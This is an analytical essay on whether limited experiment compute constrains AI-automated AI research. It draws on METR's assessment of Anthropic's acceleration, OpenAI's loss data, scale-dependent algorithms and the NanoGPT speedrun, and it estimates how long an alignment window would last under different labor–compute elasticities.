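Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for its largest training run and has another 900 for experiments. An experiment at 1% of frontier scale takes 1 unit, so the company can run 900 of them. Then software becomes ten times as efficient while the stock of chips stays the same. An experiment that produces a model as capable as the earlier experimental ones now takes a tenth of a unit, so the company can run 9,000. But the company also uses the better software in its largest run, which still takes 100 units and now produces a much more capable model. An experiment at 1% of that scale still takes 1 unit, so the company can run only 900.

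If small experiments are informative enough, the supply of experiments grows with the automated workforce, and no fixed input limits the speed of research. The limit from experiment compute is unchanged if only near-frontier experiments count.

The truth could also lie in between. Suppose that when software improves a hundredfold, researchers need trial models that would have taken ten times as much compute under the old software. Each trial then takes a tenth as much chip time as before, so the company can run ten times as many. If labor and experiments are complements, the law of motion gives an explosion only when the returns to software research (r) exceed 2, compared with 1 if small trials are enough.

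### A decade of scarcer large experiments

Davidson suggests that researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments, and he also argues from history in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. Near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were what limited algorithmic progress, he argues, it would have slowed.

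Frontier-sized training runs could be very scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips could support would have fallen by a factor of between 7 and 60. The number that the leading companies could run may have fallen by less, since their share of the chips could have grown.

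Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that a "small" experiment can now mean a test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is small next to a frontier run but uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. He thinks tests of this size probably give enough signal to identify promising ideas. This reply to Davidson is weaker than it seems, because if a few hundred chips are enough for a useful test, a company with hundreds of thousands can run a great many of them.

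A better objection is that Davidson treats measured software progress as a record of new discoveries. If much of that progress came from making training runs larger, the measured rate could have held steady even if researchers were discovering less.

### How much of the progress came from scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from by testing the old methods.

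They began with a small modern Transformer, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps made less than a twofold difference. Together, the newer components and the switch from the older LSTM design made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements the team couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

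The team then trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The two kinds of Transformer improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the modern one kept a roughly constant lead. The LSTM improved more slowly, so it fell further behind at each larger size. Epoch AI's figures of 6.3 and 26 times for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM come from these runs. (They are from the paper's first version; the current one has 7.9 and 29.) Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

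Extending the trend gives enormous numbers. At 10^23 operations, the first version of the paper implies a total gain of more than 20,000 times over the LSTM. The current version stops at the compute of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and finds 3,360. Much of the difference comes from the earlier stopping point, since the implied rates are similar, at 2.2- and 2.1-fold a year. The 3,360 is the product of three factors:

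- 352 from switching to the Transformer
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6 from everything else

The first two are scale-dependent innovations, meaning their benefit changes with the amount of compute. They account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Scale-dependent innovations make software progress hard to interpret. If a company trained a larger model every year without changing the design, its efficiency would still seem to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would not rise at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's first version to compare progress with and without growth in compute. With growth, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months,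 and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer.

This undercuts Davidson's argument from history, because steady measured progress no longer shows that researchers made discoveries at a steady rate. But it also doesn't show that a lack of near-frontier experiments held them back.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 operations, so the first version's headline figure is for a scale about a million times larger. He adds that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. In the current version, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

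The paper could equally have understated the role of scale. It credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, with a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

### What small tests miss

An innovation can be worth more at large scale and still show its promise in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models, yet the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was already growing with scale. They extrapolated from these small experiments to predict results at frontier scale, which is what Davidson hopes automated researchers will do. If that extrapolation is unreliable, their results are weaker evidence that past progress depended on scale.

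The team had hindsight, though. They knew which design would win, and they could use tuning methods that the field had spent years working out. Researchers without hindsight have extrapolated badly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI experimented on small models of several sizes to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Despite the range of sizes, their rule gave too little weight to data, partly because the models were so small. Within the range they had tested, it was not much worse than the Chinchilla rule that replaced it. The loss of efficiency grew with model size, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 3.7-fold by 2023.

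Some ideas look good only in small tests, as Alex Paino said, and filtering training data may be one of them. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped when compute was limited, but not filtering at all was best with enough compute. A company can catch such mistakes fairly easily, because they show up as soon as it runs a larger test.

Ideas that look useless in small tests are a bigger problem, since nobody may ever test them at a larger scale. Ho suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would both have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers first tested in 2019 on models small enough that memory wasn't scarce, and that became important once models grew. A careful researcher could have predicted that benefit by calculating how much memory a large model would need,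 so more thinking could replace some large experiments. It is harder to see how anyone could have calculated in advance that a large model would learn to reason.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past advances by whether they need a lot of compute to be useful. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, combining three advances that work at any scale made training 3.5 times as efficient. Published estimates of the gain from compute-dependent advances range from 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson guesses that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. However, his team tested only one size of model, and nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the Transformer and its derivatives. His study and Gundlach's therefore rest largely on the same example, the Transformer, which is weak evidence of how the next discovery will behave.

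### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what people can discover with very small experiments. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

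At least one idea from the contest carried over to much larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, originated there, and developers later used it to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An idea tested in minutes on a small model can therefore prove valuable at frontier scale, although developers still had to try Muon at that scale to find out whether it worked. METR expects that tricks suited only to small models won't carry over, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to scale.

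*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that the contest's improvements work about as well on a 1.5-billion-parameter model as on the original, with slightly larger gains at the smaller size. None of them was clearly a scale-dependent innovation like the Transformer. The contest began from a design much like 2019's GPT-2, and many early records adopted ideas that had already been published. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over seven years, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. The paper's estimate for a fixed 10^18 operations is almost the same, at 1.58. The match is partly luck, because over the years both estimates cover, 2019 to 2023, the paper's estimate is a 2.9-fold gain and the speedrun's is 6.8-fold.

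Both figures are far below Ho's best guess that software progress is tenfold a year, but they leave out gains from better data and from everything done after a model's initial training. If progress at fixed compute is this slow, a speed-up from automation would achieve less than it seems to. For example, making 1.6-fold annual progress five times faster would give a tenfold improvement in a year, which is no more than Ho thinks the industry already achieves.

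AI agents can run small experiments in huge numbers. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents spent two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes, and made about 10,000 runs in 14,000 chip-hours. That is about 0.5% of the 2.8 million hours that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took on similar chips. If runs like these were a good guide to what works at frontier scale, automated researchers would hardly be short of compute for experiments.

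Despite all those runs, the agents cut the number of steps by only 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar result from METR, whose agents quickly found inexpensive improvements but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. When experiments need this little compute, a lack of good ideas limits progress. Better models may ease that limit. On a later Prime Intellect leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to a human record of 2,600.

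### Training compute as a second bottleneck

So far the scarce input has been experiment compute, which affects how quickly researchers can make discoveries. Scale-dependent innovations suggest that training compute is scarce too, because it affects how much a discovery is worth. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of an AI system, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to 10,000, doesn't raise C, because the training run is too small to benefit. If T then rises tenfold, to 1,000, C rises a hundredfold, to a million. Economists who attributed a tenfold gain to the extra compute would record the other tenfold as software progress, even though the algorithms hadn't changed when compute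 rose.

Ho therefore suspects that estimates of the returns to research are too high. Models of a software intelligence explosion include research effort and sometimes experiment compute, but as far as he knows, none includes growth in training compute as a source of software progress. He notes that at a rate of tenfold a year, software should have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different.

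He sees two ways around this bottleneck. Automated researchers could find designs that perform far better with the training compute they already have, or accumulate many improvements that work at any scale. He suspects that both are hard, since otherwise people would already have done them, so he leans towards thinking an explosion won't happen. But he can't rule out that a huge workforce of brilliant AI researchers would succeed, which fits his 15% estimate for a 100,000-fold improvement in a year.

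The bottleneck may be weaker than the extreme model implies. A scale-dependent innovation can be valuable without any further growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have favored algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the runs available to them, as academics already do. Forethought suggests that today's far larger runs may also have made many new algorithms worth finding. If so, slow progress at small scale is a poor guide to what automated researchers would achieve.

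A training bottleneck would affect the alignment window whatever the elasticity of substitution is, because it would slow AI progress even if automated researchers could learn everything they needed from tiny experiments. It could also make the window end abruptly. In the extreme model, algorithms that are too good for current training runs go unused until the next large increase in compute, which releases their benefits all at once. A company that had spent two years in the window could then cross the rest of it in a single training run. Both points are inferences from the model, which its source uses only to discuss the speed of AI progress.

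### Gains from better data

Better data may be a way to avoid the training bottleneck. Ho suggests that automated researchers might be able to cause an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. He also notes that AI improved a lot in the year before he wrote, in early 2026, without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's success to OpenAI's work on post-training, the further training that a model gets after learning to predict text. (OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen unusually fast in 2026, but this alone doesn't separate better data from better algorithms or larger runs.)

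In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small experiments to compare old and new training data and model designs. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, and work on models mattered much less.

Gundlach is more skeptical. He estimates that better data of the same quantity made training only two to four times as efficient over roughly that period. He thinks using data well mattered more, for instance by not repeating the same text many times. He also considers data a prime example of scale-dependence. If he is right, researchers who test a new dataset on small models face the same problem as those who test a new algorithm.

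Some gains from data can't advance the frontier. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That counts as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but as Ho points out, distilling a company's best model doesn't produce a better one. Distillation could still let the company run many more automated researchers for the same money.

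## Has AI already sped up AI research despite limited compute?

Since 2025, the leading AI companies have added AI labor much faster than chips. This amounts to an uncontrolled experiment on how labor and compute affect research speed, and no company has published a controlled one. The CES formula predicts how much these additions should have sped up research, but the prediction is hard to check because outsiders don't know how much useful labor the companies gained or how much extra compute they gave to experiments.

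### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has progressed about twice as fast in the year since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

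The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

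Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic moved to Claude Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the data. But any jump could reflect a larger training run more than faster research.

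Capability trends have changed pace before for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began rising two to three times as fast around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the time, companies were using more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration.

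METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The first conclusion is about training runs, so it leaves open whether Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments.

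### How much faster are the researchers?

If models improve twice as fast and training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if software used to supply half of the improvement, it has to triple for the total to double. If it used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

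Labor must have increased by even more, since researchers also need experiments. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, in which labor must increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, she takes a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labor. She then raises this to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra interprets such a figure as every researcher having about ten days of working time for each calendar day, which is worth much more than ten times the staff.

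Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, reached a lower estimate from different data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

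The estimate depends little on whether code and other research work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding speed rises by much more than that. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough. These two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate stays between 2.7 and 2.9 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. But this elasticity is between code and other research work, not between labor and experiments.

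To get from researchers to research, Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research output = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

Kwa lists several reasons why eight times the code may not be worth eight times as much:

- **AI writes longer code.** In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.8, which would lower his estimate to about 2.1.
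- **Some of the code is barely useful.** People write things with AI that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Commenters added that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into its products, not its research.
- **AI may help least with the most important code.** Extra lines would then overstate the extra value.
- **People may misjudge where AI helps.** In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

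He thinks longer code explains only part of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level over two quarters when AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate is about 2.5, which could be too low if AI also helps with work other than coding.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a doubling of researcher productivity is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush calculates that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and about half the code has little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's method would then estimate that researchers are 1.6 times as productive and that research is only 1.3 times as fast.

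Anthropic's estimates were lower than METR's but have risen. In April 2026, it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and said AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgment. Kwa notes that this is compatible with his estimate, which was about the researchers, while Anthropic's was about the overall pace of progress. By August, Anthropic's public report said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

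### OpenAI's falling loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Jakub Pachocki wants AI companies to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

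In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to loss data from 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows, would have predicted a slowdown.

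The faster fall in loss doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers are seven times as productive. Loss measures the quality of a trained model, which depends on the size of the training run as well as on research. Even with no change in software, a company that suddenly trained much larger models would report a faster fall in loss, and OpenAI plans to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as it budgeted for 2025.

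The timing of training runs can also produce a sharp break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and then used compute that had been available all along. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. gw isn't certain of this explanation but considers it the best one so far.

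At the two fitted rates, loss fell by roughly 0.2 in total from 2022 to late 2026, or about 0.05 a year. If research advanced steadily over that period but its results reached the models late, 0.05 would be a better estimate of the normal yearly rate than 0.022. The recent fall would then be about three times as fast as normal, and much of it would come from a backlog of earlier research that OpenAI can use only once.

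Pretraining loss also leaves out much of the work OpenAI's researchers did during the slow period. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-5 owed much of its success to reinforcement learning. A company that moves researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning and back will report slow progress in loss followed by fast progress, even if its total research output never changes.

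OpenAI's loss has departed from its old trend, but two broad capability indexes have not departed from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note that proposes an explanation. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. If so, a better base model doesn't immediately bring an equal gain in what the finished product can do. METR presents this as a tentative idea that has had less review than its main research.

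### The compute behind the speed-up

All these figures are harder to interpret because experiment compute has been growing too. The earlier pace of progress already depended on such growth, so it matters whether compute has recently grown faster than before. If it has accelerated along with labor, we can learn little about ρ from these figures, just as we could learn little from earlier years, when compute and labor grew together.

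*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably added experiment compute along with labor. When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so extra experiment compute becomes more valuable. If the company responded by increasing compute in proportion, then by Greenblatt's formula, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. This is consistent with METR's statement about training compute. It is also consistent with METR's finding that experiment compute will not be a significant bottleneck over the next year, since Anthropic can avoid one by buying or reassigning chips.

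Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher who reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. We would expect this if labor and experiments are complements and labor has become more plentiful. But researchers felt short of compute before AI could help them, so we can't tell from this remark how tight the limit has become.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each unit of compute costs the same however much Anthropic uses. In practice, using more chips for experiments may leave fewer for training or for customers. If each doubling of experiment compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would add much less of it, and AI's share would return to 80%. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but finds this hard to believe because the company has had a year to do so.

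The dispute is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect, including the part due to the extra compute. But estimating ρ requires separate figures for labor and compute. With equal weights on the two and ρ = 0, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes about six to nine times the labor if experiment compute stays on its old trend. If compute rises in proportion to labor, it takes only 2.5 to 3 times the labor, which is close to Kwa's estimate for coding alone.

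We can't tell from public data which of these happened. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about 3.3 times Epoch AI's estimate for an average quarter of 2025. But the bill includes the cost of serving customers, and it may not have grown faster than in earlier years. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Such reports could help answer the question if they separated experiments from other research and included data from before October 2025.

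Growth in training compute can also inflate estimates of software progress, because some innovations help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match it. The new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests them at 2025's scale, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient. The second figure is the relevant one when compute can't grow. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small for companies that measure progress every few months, since compute doesn't grow much in that time.

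### What do the speed-ups say about ρ?

The table shows how much labor would have to increase to produce each speed-up in software progress, assuming that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend and that the compute share is one-half.

| Speed-up | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4 times the labor | 4.5 | 5.2 | unlimited |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 7.7 | 11 | impossible |
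| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 22 | impossible |
| 5 times | 25 | 54 | 1,700 | impossible |
| 7 times | 49 | 180 | impossible | impossible |

A doubling of software progress is possible in every column except the last, where it would take infinite labor. Kwa's figure of 1.8 is possible in all of them. If Cotra is right that software progress at Anthropic has sped up by 2.5 to 3 times, a ρ of −1 is too low, which would exclude an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, the bottom of Oberfield and Raval's range for American factories. It would not exclude the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used, which caps the speedup at 5 times.

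The result depends on the compute share, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two-thirds for OpenAI. If Anthropic's share is similar, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 is 2.6, so a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would be near or above it. If both figures are right, either Anthropic gave its researchers unusually large amounts of extra compute or the speed-up is smaller than Cotra thinks. Both are plausible. At the bottom of METR's range, where models improve only 1.3 times as fast, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, which is well below the ceiling.

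Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion without estimating ρ. He thinks Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He doesn't think it tests the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. In a version posted six days earlier, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" the extreme view. In the later version he is more careful and allows that growth in experiment compute may have sped up too.

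Data on labor would help only a little in choosing among the remaining values of ρ. If Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive, the formula predicts a speed-up of 3.5 for ρ = 0, 3.0 for ρ = −0.2 and 2.6 for ρ = −0.4. METR's range for the overall improvement, 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to a speed-up in software progress of about 1.5 to 5 times, and all three predictions fall within that range. The figure of 12 is also informal, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

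A sustained sevenfold speed-up would be much more informative. With a compute share of one-half, a ρ of −0.4 caps the speed-up at 5.7, so no amount of labor could produce a sevenfold one. At ρ = −0.2, it would take 180 times the labor. OpenAI's loss data don't show a sevenfold research speed-up, because they combine the effects of research, larger training runs and perhaps a two-year backlog. Even a real sevenfold speed-up would be compatible with a ρ of −0.4 if the compute share were one-third, which raises the ceiling to about 16.

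The evidence so far is therefore compatible with both Davidson's range for ρ (−0.2 to 0) and the elasticity for factories that Erdil and Barnett used. A clearer test may come soon if useful AI labor keeps growing faster than experiment compute. With labor at 100 times its old level and compute on its old trend, the formula predicts that software progress would be 10, 6 or 4 times as fast for ρ = 0, −0.2 or −0.4. If software used to supply half of the improvement in models, models would then improve about 5.5, 3.5 or 2.5 times as fast as they used to. An index such as AECI should be enough to distinguish the fastest of these rates from the slowest.

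### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

AI can double the pace of AI progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress keeps accelerating after human labor and compute stop growing if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents came out. They call this calculation rough and say the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

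Their estimate is from September 2026, before METR published its assessment, but the newer figures don't clearly change it. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If those points are the same size as ECI points, and all of the 12-fold uplift staff report came within the past year, each one-point rise made researchers about 9% more productive. The figure would be lower if some of the uplift came earlier or if staff are overestimating it. It could be higher for the most recent points, since the effect seems to be growing.

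A shortage of experiments would make the threshold harder to reach. The 9% comes from reports about engineers, so it may measure only the gain in labor productivity. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, making labor 9% more productive speeds up research by only about 4%. Each point would then have to raise labor productivity by about 32% to make research 15% faster. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute, human judgment, data, and the compute that runs the AI researchers as things that could weaken the feedback.

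Tadepalli's simulations, in which progress explodes 49% of the time, deliberately leave out the shortage of compute for experiments. In his model, "compute" means only the chips that run the AI researchers. Progress explodes if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and the number of chips needed to run each AI researcher falls fast enough. Both are necessary, because taking over more tasks without needing fewer chips per researcher spreads the same chips more thinly, and if AI doesn't take over more tasks, the work left to humans limits progress.

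He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for efficiency, which is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations. The outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Progress never explodes in simulations that assume a rate in the lowest fifth of the range, but it does in 85% of those that assume a rate in the highest fifth.

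Adding a need for experiments to his model could only lower the 49%. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a compute share of one-half, the returns to efficiency would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. The chance of that is about 8% if the uncertainty around his central estimate is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of useful experiments, the chance would be close to zero, though a temporary burst would still be possible.

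## How much does the elasticity change the length of the window?

The faster software improves, the sooner the alignment window closes, so the window's length depends on the elasticity. A made-up example shows roughly how much the length varies, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how much progress separates useful AI from dangerous AI.

Suppose the gap is three years of software progress at the pace before automation. When the window opens, automation multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000 overnight, while experiment compute stays fixed. The window then lasts 36 months divided by the speed-up from the CES formula. With a compute share (α) of one-half, this gives:

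| ρ | σ | Speed-up | Length of the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 18 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 7 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 3.5 months |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | 1 month |

The window lasts 8 months at an elasticity of 0.7, Erdil and Barnett's figure from factories. With Davidson's range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, it lasts 1 to 3.5 months. So if Erdil and Barnett are right, alignment researchers have more than twice as long as they would under Davidson's range, but only 4.5 to 7 months more.

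No value of the elasticity makes this window longer than 36 months, its length without automation. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the speed-up falls toward 1 and research continues at its old pace, because in the formula researchers who can't run experiments neither speed research up nor slow it down. A compute shortage therefore limits how much automation shortens the window but doesn't lengthen it. The window would last longer than 36 months only if something slowed research below its old pace, such as a cut in experiment compute.

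### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes the example in six ways and gives the length of the window in months.

| Change to the example | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 18 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Compute share of two-thirds | 24 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Compute share of one-third | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Half of the progress comes from growing compute | 24 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
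| Labor grows gradually | 20 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Ideas get harder to find and compute keeps growing | 28 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten-year gap | 60 | 25 | 12 | 4 |

The compute share matters about as much as the elasticity. At ρ = −0.4, raising the share from one-half to two-thirds doubles the window, and so does lowering ρ from −0.2 to −0.4. Davidson's lower value of −0.2 and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of a two-thirds compute share for OpenAI together imply a window of 9 months, slightly longer than the factory elasticity gives with equal weights.

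AI also improves because companies train larger models using more compute. Suppose the gap is three years of total progress, half of which came from growing training compute before automation. Automation speeds up only the software half, so at ρ = −0.4 overall progress is (1 + 4.9)/2, or about 2.9, times as fast, and the window lasts 12 months. This assumes that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If it stopped growing, software would have to supply all the progress, and the window would last about 15 months.

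A thousandfold increase in labor overnight is unrealistic. If labor instead grows tenfold every six months until it reaches a thousand times its old level, the window ranges only from 11 to 20 months, depending on the elasticity. The company has already crossed most of the gap by the time labor is plentiful enough for the elasticity to matter much. Gradual automation makes the biggest difference at ρ = 0, where the window grows from 1 month to 11.

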